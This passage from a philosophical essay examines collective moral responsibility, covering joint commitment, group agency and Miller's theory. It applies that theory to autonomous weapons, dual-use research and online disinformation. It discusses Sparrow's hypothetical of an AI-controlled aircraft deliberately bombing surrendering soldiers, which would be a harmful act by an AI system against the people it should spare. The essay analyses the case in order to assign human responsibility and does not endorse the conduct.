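In the Shopping Spree example, a store manager stops two strangers and offers each a $500 gift certificate if they can bring crushed peanuts, cherries, whipped cream and ice cream to checkout five within twenty seconds. The peanuts and cherries are on one side of the store, and the whipped cream and ice cream are on the other. The buzzer sounds before the strangers can talk. Each runs to the nearer side, glancing back to check that the other is doing the same, and they succeed. Kopec and Miller say this is a joint action, and so involves a shared intention, but that neither stranger has committed to anything. If one had wandered off to do her usual shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her.

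Gilbert might insist that a rebuke would be justified. Kopec and Miller reply that the abandoned shopper's irritation would be understandable, but that this would not justify a rebuke. They also suspect that anyone who sides with Gilbert here is thinking of a moral duty to help a stranger get $500 with trivial effort. To remove that influence, they change the prize to something worthless, such as congratulations over the loudspeaker, and say that a rebuke would then be completely unjustified. But Gilbert has a better reply, which is that Jake and Kirsten committed themselves with a glance, so perhaps the shoppers did too when they looked back and saw each other running. It would not be strange for one of them to shout "You can't stop now!" even with only a loudspeaker announcement at stake. Shopping Spree is therefore less convincing than Saboteurs.

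### Testing the intuitions

These arguments depend on what seems obvious to the people making them. In *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, Michael and Butterfill (2022) tested Gilbert's cases in three online experiments with 92, 91 and 63 participants. In the first, one group read that Ned and Olive were simply hiking to the top, another read Gilbert's story, in which both have secretly given up, and a third read about two people who happened to be on the same path but had no joint plan. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether Olive's statement to Pam was accurate, and whether the two had a commitment and an obligation to walk to the top. The second experiment replaced "Our intention is to hike" with the more natural "We will walk". The third used a five-set tennis match that both players privately plan to abandon after the second set, and omitted the group that read about people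 with no joint plan.

| Average agreement (out of 5) | Ordinary joint plan | Both have secretly given up | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike 1: statement accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Hike 1: commitment | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Hike 2: statement accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Hike 2: commitment | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis: statement accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 | – |
| Tennis: commitment | 3.70 | 2.83 | – |

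If Gilbert is right, the first two columns should be about the same and the third lower. In the hiking experiments, the second column is much lower than the first and close to the third. (The paper reports the gap between 2.43 and 2.86 for Olive's statement as statistically significant, but the effect size it gives is too small for that in groups of about thirty, and its discussion says there was no such difference.) The tennis result is more favourable to Gilbert, because the two ratings of the players' statement did not differ significantly, although the ratings of commitment did. Answers about obligation did not vary significantly with the story in any experiment. Michael and Butterfill suggest that "obligation" may have sounded too strong for a casual hike.

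The results are awkward for Gilbert in particular, because her theory says that people who share an intention understand that they have these obligations. But they do not refute her, since participants may have marked Olive down for misleading Pam rather than for saying something false. The experiments also included no story in which only one person gives up, so Gilbert could still be right that Ned alone cannot cancel the plan. The results give Kopec and Miller little reassurance either, because their counterexamples rest on the same sort of intuition, the experiments did not test those counterexamples, and the tennis result suggests that small changes in a story can matter a lot. Michael and Butterfill conclude that intuitions, even when collected systematically, may be a poor basis for theories of joint action.

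Even if Gilbert were right about shared intention, she would need a further argument about blame. She believes groups can be morally responsible in much the same way as individuals, and Mäkelä has argued since 2000 that her account of plural subjects cannot support this view. A commitment can bind two people to each other without there being a third thing that deserves blame when they carry it out.

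### Pettit and the tenure committee

Pettit developed his argument with Christian List, and Copp has used a similar one. It starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose a university gives tenure only to candidates who are excellent in research, teaching and service. A committee of three considers a candidate called Borderline, and each member thinks Borderline is excellent in just two areas.

| | Research | Teaching | Service | Excellent in all three? |
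|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote | 2–1 for | 2–1 for | 2–1 for | 0–3 against |

Every member thinks that Borderline does not meet the standard, so they would unanimously vote no if they voted directly on that question. But if they vote on each area and let the decision follow from the results, Borderline gets tenure.

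A committee that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself, holding that Borderline is excellent in each of the three areas but not in all three, which no member believes. To stay consistent, it has to let its answers to some questions settle its answers to others, and it may then reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Pettit says that groups organised in this way are "minded in a way starkly discontinuous with the mentality of their members". He and List mean that such a group has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to act on both, which is all that they require of an agent. They still accept that what the group does is fixed by what its members do.

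Miller replies that the committee, like the voters in an election, is using a joint institutional mechanism. Two friends who toss a coin to settle a dispute are using a simple joint mechanism, which becomes institutional when cricket teams use it to decide who bats first. A joint mechanism, unlike a joint action, is defined by the operation that turns people's actions into a result, not by the particular actions that go into it. Voters who switch from Smith to Jones are still using the same mechanism, but a country that moves to proportional representation has adopted a different one.

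Another of Miller's examples is LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated by averaging the rates that banks submitted, after removing outliers. The people submitting rates had the collective end that there be an average, but not that it be any particular figure, such as 3 per cent. The average could easily be a figure that no bank had submitted, and nobody would conclude that the banks had a collective mind that believed in it. Miller thinks the committee's verdict is similar. Each member has the collective end that the procedure decide the matter, which is compatible with a result that nobody prefers. The only other step is to infer excellence in all three areas from excellence in each. Each member does this in her own head, whether she takes the premises from her own assessments or from the votes.

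Miller is right that no reasoning takes place outside the members' heads, but List and Pettit do not need to deny it. Their argument depends on the committee's verdicts working as an agent's beliefs do, by fitting together and guiding what the university does. And if the committee believes that Borderline is excellent in all three areas, no member shares that belief. Miller can answer that nobody needs to believe it. He says elections depend on a performative convention, under which doing one thing counts as doing another, so that getting the most votes counts as becoming the legitimate office-holder. Three majority votes can likewise count as a finding of excellence. The members can act on that finding while thinking it false, just as a judge can pass sentence after a verdict she disagrees with.

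The comparison with an average is less convincing for a committee that sits for years and has to make each decision consistent with earlier ones, because an average has no such requirement. But here too it is people who look up the old decisions and work out what follows from them. Miller appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more entities than we need, and concludes that we do not need to assume the group has a mind. List and Pettit could reply that they have not added an entity, only noticed that the organised members meet the conditions for being an agent. The two sides then agree about everything the individuals do and think, but still disagree about whether the committee can be to blame.

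### Blame that seems to belong to nobody

As Mäkelä sets out Copp's argument, we are sometimes right to blame a group when it would be a mistake to blame any of its members for anything relevantly related. If so, the group must be an agent over and above them. Copp defended this view in 2007 as the collective moral autonomy thesis. Miller replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Social Philosophy* with *Against the collective moral autonomy thesis*, and returned to the argument more briefly in 2018.

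The tenure committee can serve as Copp's example if we suppose that the only available procedure is flawed and treats Borderline unjustly. Somebody must be responsible for the wrong. The members only followed the procedure, so they seem not to be to blame, which leaves the committee. Miller replies that the members could have refused to take part. If refusing would have been worse, perhaps because the procedure treats most candidates fairly, then they did the right thing overall. They are still jointly responsible for wronging Borderline, because they accepted the procedure and used it, but they are not culpable. They also cannot plead that they did not foresee this result, because anyone who uses such a mechanism should know that it can produce bad results.

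This seems to be the right answer, because it explains why the members might owe Borderline an apology without deserving blame. Individuals sometimes wrong one person to avoid doing something worse, and we do not look for a second agent to blame, which counts against the reply Copp could make that every wrong must have a culprit. Blaming the committee would also be strange, because if the members are excused for lack of a better procedure, the committee had no better procedure either. Copp needs a case in which the group had an option that its members, acting together, did not have, and it is difficult to imagine one.

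Mäkelä goes further and argues that blaming groups would be unfair even if they are agents. Pettit says that an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge the value of its options and has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgement. Mäkelä accepts these conditions but argues that groups, because of how they are constituted, cannot meet them in a way that would make blame fair. List and Pettit reply that control is no more mysterious in groups than in individuals, and that a group can control an action in one way while its members control it in another. Smiley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that they still have not explained what a group's control consists in.

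The hardest cases for Miller are disasters in which many people are slightly at fault. The survey *Responsibility Gaps* describes one of Pettit's examples, a ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive what seemed a fitting penalty. Pettit sees a "deficit" in the moral accounts, because the blame individuals deserve falls short of what the deaths seem to call for.

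Miller's theory can reduce this deficit because it makes each participant in a joint action responsible for the whole outcome, not just a fraction of it. The same should hold for people who jointly fail in a duty, such as the duty to run a safe ferry. The managers had more power over the company's routines than the crew did, so they probably deserve more of the blame. Some deficit may remain if every fault was small, but this can happen with one person too. A driver who glances away for a second and kills a child has done something terrible through a minor fault, and nobody supposes that another agent must be guilty of the rest.

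Pettit could answer that the company's fault was not minor, since the inquiry called it extremely sloppy. If a few managers let the routines decay, they are seriously to blame and there is no deficit. If the decay took decades, and each manager inherited a system only slightly worse than the one before, then the company's record is much worse than that of anyone in it. Miller would have to say that the sloppiness was a serious defect in how the company worked but not a serious moral fault in anyone. List and Pettit also defend blaming groups because it can persuade members to change their ways. Miller can accept fines and public condemnation for that purpose, since he allows courts to treat companies as if they were moral agents. But his view still leaves nobody who deserves as much blame as the bereaved feel the deaths require.

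## What the theory implies for autonomous weapons, dual-use science and cybersecurity

In Pettit's ferry case, individuals seemed to deserve some blame, but less than the deaths warranted. Autonomous weapons seem to raise a worse problem, since a machine might massacre people without anyone being to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems we cannot properly hold anyone morally responsible.

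Robert Sparrow made the argument famous in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his best-known case, quoted in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an aircraft under AI control deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error. He argues that no one can be held responsible for the deaths. The designers could not predict what the system would do, because it learns from experience. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not control its choice of target. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody could meaningfully punish it. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

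### Miller's reply

In April 2025, Miller published *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a policy note for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. In it, he denies that there is a moral responsibility gap, though he allows that there may be a legal one. In a longer version, published that October in *Ethics and Information Technology*, he writes more cautiously that there is "arguably" no moral gap.

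Miller's main point is that if a weapon is unpredictable and could kill many people, the politicians and commanders who deploy it either know this or should know it. They are therefore morally responsible if it kills people unjustly. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information are jointly responsible with them. Miller rejects the excuse that nobody understands how the AI works, because he thinks such ignorance calls for precaution.

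Miller agrees with Sparrow that the machine is not responsible. It can control a weapon in that it processes data, selects among options and corrects itself using feedback, but human control also requires free will and the ability to respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. Programmers can at best give a machine non-moral stand-ins for moral rules, such as shooting only at armed bipeds in light blue uniforms with no other bipeds nearby. Miller also predicts that no such stand-ins will ever match the judgement of a good soldier. This prediction is less secure, since a machine might reach the right verdicts without grasping why they are right, but his argument about responsibility does not depend on it.

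Miller illustrates shared responsibility with a drone strike in which humans make all the decisions. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study close-up video from a drone and correctly conclude that he is, and their commander orders the operator to fire. Miller then simplifies the case to two people, Analyst and Operator. Operator will fire only if Analyst confirms what the man is doing, and Analyst would not report it without expecting Operator to fire. Their conditional collective end is that the man die if and only if they know he is laying a bomb.

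The analysts are responsible for identifying the target correctly, and they must reach their own judgement without relying too much on AI. The operator is responsible for firing, even under orders, because he freely pulls the trigger and should refuse if the attack would be unlawful. The commander is responsible for connecting these two actions by accepting the identification and giving the order. All of them, including the soldier on the ground, are jointly morally responsible for the man's death.

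An army's rules might still make only the commander institutionally responsible. Miller would close legal gaps by changing such rules to give people joint duties and make them liable if they fail in them. He suggests that a whole unit could be criminally liable. The unit would consist of the jointly culpable people, possibly including those who failed to report what others did, and commanders would normally face heavier punishment.

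If AI systems replaced Analyst and Operator, Miller thinks they could not act jointly. Each would have an end that people had programmed into it, and only the second would depend on the first. He also thinks two machines that depended on each other might be deadlocked, each waiting for the other to pull its trigger. This seems wrong, because engineers can make two computers exchange ready signals and then act at a set time. But Miller's reason for not blaming machines, that they cannot understand moral reasons, would still apply if they could act jointly. In an article on robots and institutional roles, Miller says he simply adopts his own theories of joint action and institutions, because an applied article has no room to settle the disputes about them. His claims about technology therefore give those theories little independent support.

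### Deaths that nobody meant to cause

The drone crew did what they set out to do. Suppose instead that an autonomous drone on patrol destroys a bus full of civilians because its software has misclassified the bus as a troop carrier. Nobody had the passengers' deaths as an end. An engineer who finished the software five years earlier, for a company that sells to several armies, may not have known about the war. Perhaps the engineer, the commander and the operator all wanted the weapon to hit only legitimate targets, which would make them a chain of institutional responsibility like the detectives and jurors. But then the destruction of the bus is like a wrongful conviction, the opposite of their collective end, so Miller's inference from joint action to joint moral responsibility does not cover it.

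These people's responsibility rests on Miller's other premise, that they knew or should have known about the danger. This is an ordinary principle about recklessness and negligence, and it applies equally to one person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground. The theory of joint action can add that commanders who decide together to deploy the drone are jointly responsible for deploying it. To hold them jointly responsible for the passengers' deaths as well, Miller needs a further premise, that people who act jointly are responsible for the harms they should have foreseen as well as for their ends. That is plausible, and he assumed something similar when he said that anyone who uses a voting procedure should know that it can produce bad results. But voters want whoever gets the most votes to win, and no one involved with the drone has a similar wish that whoever the software selects should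 die.

Sparrow could object that this misses his point. He accepts that a commander remains responsible for a weapon that is merely unreliable, as with long-range artillery, but his argument is about a machine that makes its own choices. Miller answers that machines have no intentions, only functional states comparable to those of the immune system. This is a substantial claim about minds, and his account of joint action does not support it. He may not need the claim, though, because someone who gives a gun to a violent stranger is partly responsible for the shooting that follows, even though the stranger chose to shoot.

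Johannes Himmelreich reached a similar conclusion in 2019 without relying on the idea of joint action. He imagines a commander who orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. She controls whether the weapon goes out, and so whether anyone faces the risk, but not which targets it bombs, since the same order in a similar situation might have led to a different bombing or to none. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random, and who is obviously responsible even though he can't choose the victim.

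On Himmelreich's view, the commander must answer for taking the risk but is not necessarily to blame, like the leader of a sensible mountain rescue in which a ranger dies. Strictly, Himmelreich holds the commander responsible for the risk and not for the particular bombing, whereas Miller holds people responsible for the bad outcome itself, which is probably closer to what the families of the bus passengers would want. Himmelreich also leaves open what difference it makes that armies are complex organisations, and Miller's theory is more useful on that question.

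Isaac Taylor doubts that holding groups responsible instead of individuals helps much. His *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), presented at Stockholm University's Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy in 2022, argues that existing models of collective responsibility either do not apply to the use of AI or do not remove the drawbacks of having no one responsible. The bus case illustrates the first problem for Miller. If a dozen engineers and officers had each made a small mistake, the second problem would be Pettit's deficit again. *Responsibility Gaps* discusses the same worry about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the Mount Erebus plane crash.

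Wood (2024) replied to Taylor that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. This is right about most cases, but "everything" is too strong. If a saboteur secretly rewrote the drone's software after it had been carefully tested, the commander would not be responsible for what happened to the bus. Wood's point also helps Miller less than it might seem, because if the commander is obviously responsible, we need a theory of joint action only to explain how responsibility extends to others, not to find someone to blame. Miller's theory explains this well for officers who plan an operation together, but a duty to test the software and disclose its faults better explains the distant engineer's responsibility.

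Sometimes nobody is to blame because everyone took reasonable care. Miller can accept this because he distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, would assign accountability according to what is fair and effective, without requiring that anyone be directly morally responsible. That would make it easier to require the manufacturer to compensate the passengers' families when none of its staff was at fault. Miller could support compensation too, but he could not justify punishing a unit in such a case, because he bases its criminal liability on the culpability of its members. Even a culpable commander may go unpunished. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2024) concludes that the theoretical basis for holding commanders responsible appears robust but that applying it raises significant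 concerns.

### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Miller's verdicts on particular weapons depend on what people can do once a mission has started.

| Type of weapon | Human control during the mission | Miller's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | It attacks only if a person decides that it should | Permissible in principle in war, and preferable wherever it is adequate |
| Human on the loop | It attacks automatically, but a person can override it | Sometimes permissible, where a human-in-the-loop weapon would not work |
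| Human out of the loop | Nobody can intervene | Should be prohibited |

With a human-in-the-loop weapon, AI might find a camouflaged vehicle in a huge forest. An analyst would check that the people in it were enemy combatants, and the operator would follow the commander's instructions to lock the weapon onto them. Miller rejects all these weapons for peacetime law enforcement. He allows that human-in-the-loop weapons might be justified against terrorist leaders in lawless regions, if their identity is certain and no civilians are nearby.

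Miller divides human-on-the-loop weapons into three kinds. With the first, people have enough time and information to judge every target. The second, the only kind in the policy note, includes an anti-aircraft system on a warship under attack by a squadron of planes, with no civilians in the area. The crew can stop the system but can't assess each plane, and it might shoot down an ally's aircraft by mistake. Miller thinks deploying it could be justified. In that case, the commanders who jointly decide to deploy it are responsible for the results, and the operator is responsible if he fails to override it when he should.

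The third kind is for use against a single attacker, such as a suicide bomber about to destroy much of a city. Civilians are close by, and the operator could physically override the weapon but has no time to make an informed judgement. Miller thinks even this might be justified, because the harm would be massive if the weapon did not fire.

In this last case the override is nearly useless, so the weapon is hard to distinguish from one with a human out of the loop. Miller would prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons because they do not allow meaningful human control, and he finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. One reason is that an enemy can disable the override by jamming a drone's radio link. Miller says that control comes in degrees, and that the amount needed depends on factors such as the weapon's firepower and range, whether civilians are near, and what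 is at stake. By those standards, a short-range drone with a small charge might be acceptable over trenches that civilians left long ago, even without an override. The policy note comes close to this view when it suggests that a lightly armed autonomous weapon might well be justified for a country in Ukraine's position. Miller's reasons support a ban on nuclear-armed autonomous weapons much better than a ban on every weapon without an override.

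These verdicts rest on Miller's claims about machines and on the principles of just war, such as the ban on deliberately targeting civilians. None of them depends on his individualism, so someone who believes that armies are group agents could accept them all.

### Dual-use science and the web of prevention

Research is dual-use if people can use it to do serious harm as well as good. In 2001, Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus had produced a strain that killed even some vaccinated mice. The worry was that someone might do the same to a human virus. But a terrorist who did so would not be acting jointly with the scientists, whose collective end was to control a pest. Miller's analysis of joint action therefore does not make the scientists jointly responsible for the attack.

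Miller addresses such problems with what he calls a web of prevention, the combined institutional duties and safeguards meant to stop people from misusing a technology. He uses the idea in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018) and in chapter 7 of the 2024 book on cybersecurity he wrote with Terry Bossomaier. For mousepox, a web might include laboratory security, a committee that reviews experiments in advance, journal editors who consider leaving out methods, and a government that licenses work on dangerous viruses.

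This fits the theory of joint action quite well. The people in the web can share the collective end of preventing misuse, and they depend on one another, since a journal achieves little by withholding a method that another journal prints. Their responsibility is prospective, meaning it concerns what they ought to do. Miller holds that people who fail in a prospective responsibility become responsible for the failure. A careless committee and a careless regulator could therefore be jointly responsible for not preventing an attack, although only the terrorist carried it out. Assigning roles also helps with the problem Held's subway passengers faced, because an inspector with a definite job can't excuse herself by saying she was waiting for someone else to act.

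The theory does not show that anyone ought to adopt the end of preventing misuse. For that, Miller needs a moral premise, for instance that people who can together prevent a catastrophe without unreasonable sacrifice should do so. He also needs a way to weigh the losses that prevention may cause, because a method that helps a terrorist may also help someone developing a vaccine.

### An online propaganda campaign

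In *Cybersecurity, Ethics and Collective Responsibility*, a lecture outline based on the 2024 book, Miller defines cybersecurity as the security of cyberspace. A narrower definition covers only data, which attackers can steal, alter or make unavailable, as when a gang encrypts a hospital's records and demands a ransom. Miller thinks the narrower definition leaves out the harm people do by communicating online. One of his examples is the Internet Research Agency, an organisation linked to Russia that used fake social media accounts to spread disinformation and influence a US election. He reports that 126 million people viewed false or misleading Russian content on Facebook.

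On Miller's theory, the agency's staff were jointly responsible for the campaign if some invented the accounts and others wrote the posts, all to influence the election. Americans who shared the posts because they believed them were more like Ben when he carries explosives he thinks are furniture. They may have been careless, but they were not parties to the joint action.

Facebook's employees were not trying to help Russia either. Miller objects that social media companies promote sensational content to keep people online and sell advertising. Since they already curate and censor what users see, he thinks they have the ability and the responsibility to regulate that content. He would make them legally liable for it, as publishers are, and license the largest platforms only if they obey the law, for example by removing illegal material.

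These duties depend on Miller's view that businesses ought ultimately to serve collective goods, in this case a public forum for political discussion. But he also suggests that the companies' primary goal may be to maximise the hours people spend on their sites. If so, their employees ought to have the forum as an end but don't, and it can't make them responsible in the way that a shared end makes the propagandists responsible.

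Miller gives other parties duties too. Account holders would have to register with an independent authority, which would give each a unique identifier, and police with a warrant could find out who was behind an unlawful post. An independent fact-checking body could get demonstrably false content removed if bots, fake accounts or manipulative targeting had significantly amplified it. News organisations and universities would run an independent part of each platform, which the platform's advertising would fund. Miller also thinks citizens have a joint right to ban foreign state actors from addressing them through mass media, and recommends that platforms revoke the accounts of Russian and Chinese state actors.

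All this depends on premises about free speech. Miller holds that nobody has a moral right to amplify a message with bots or fake accounts, and that influential political speakers in liberal democracies have no basic right to anonymity. He exempts dissidents in authoritarian states, who may need anonymity to avoid arrest or torture. Someone could accept his theory of joint action and still reject the register, because a later government might use it to find its critics. The exemption for dissidents would not help people who had registered while their country was still a democracy.
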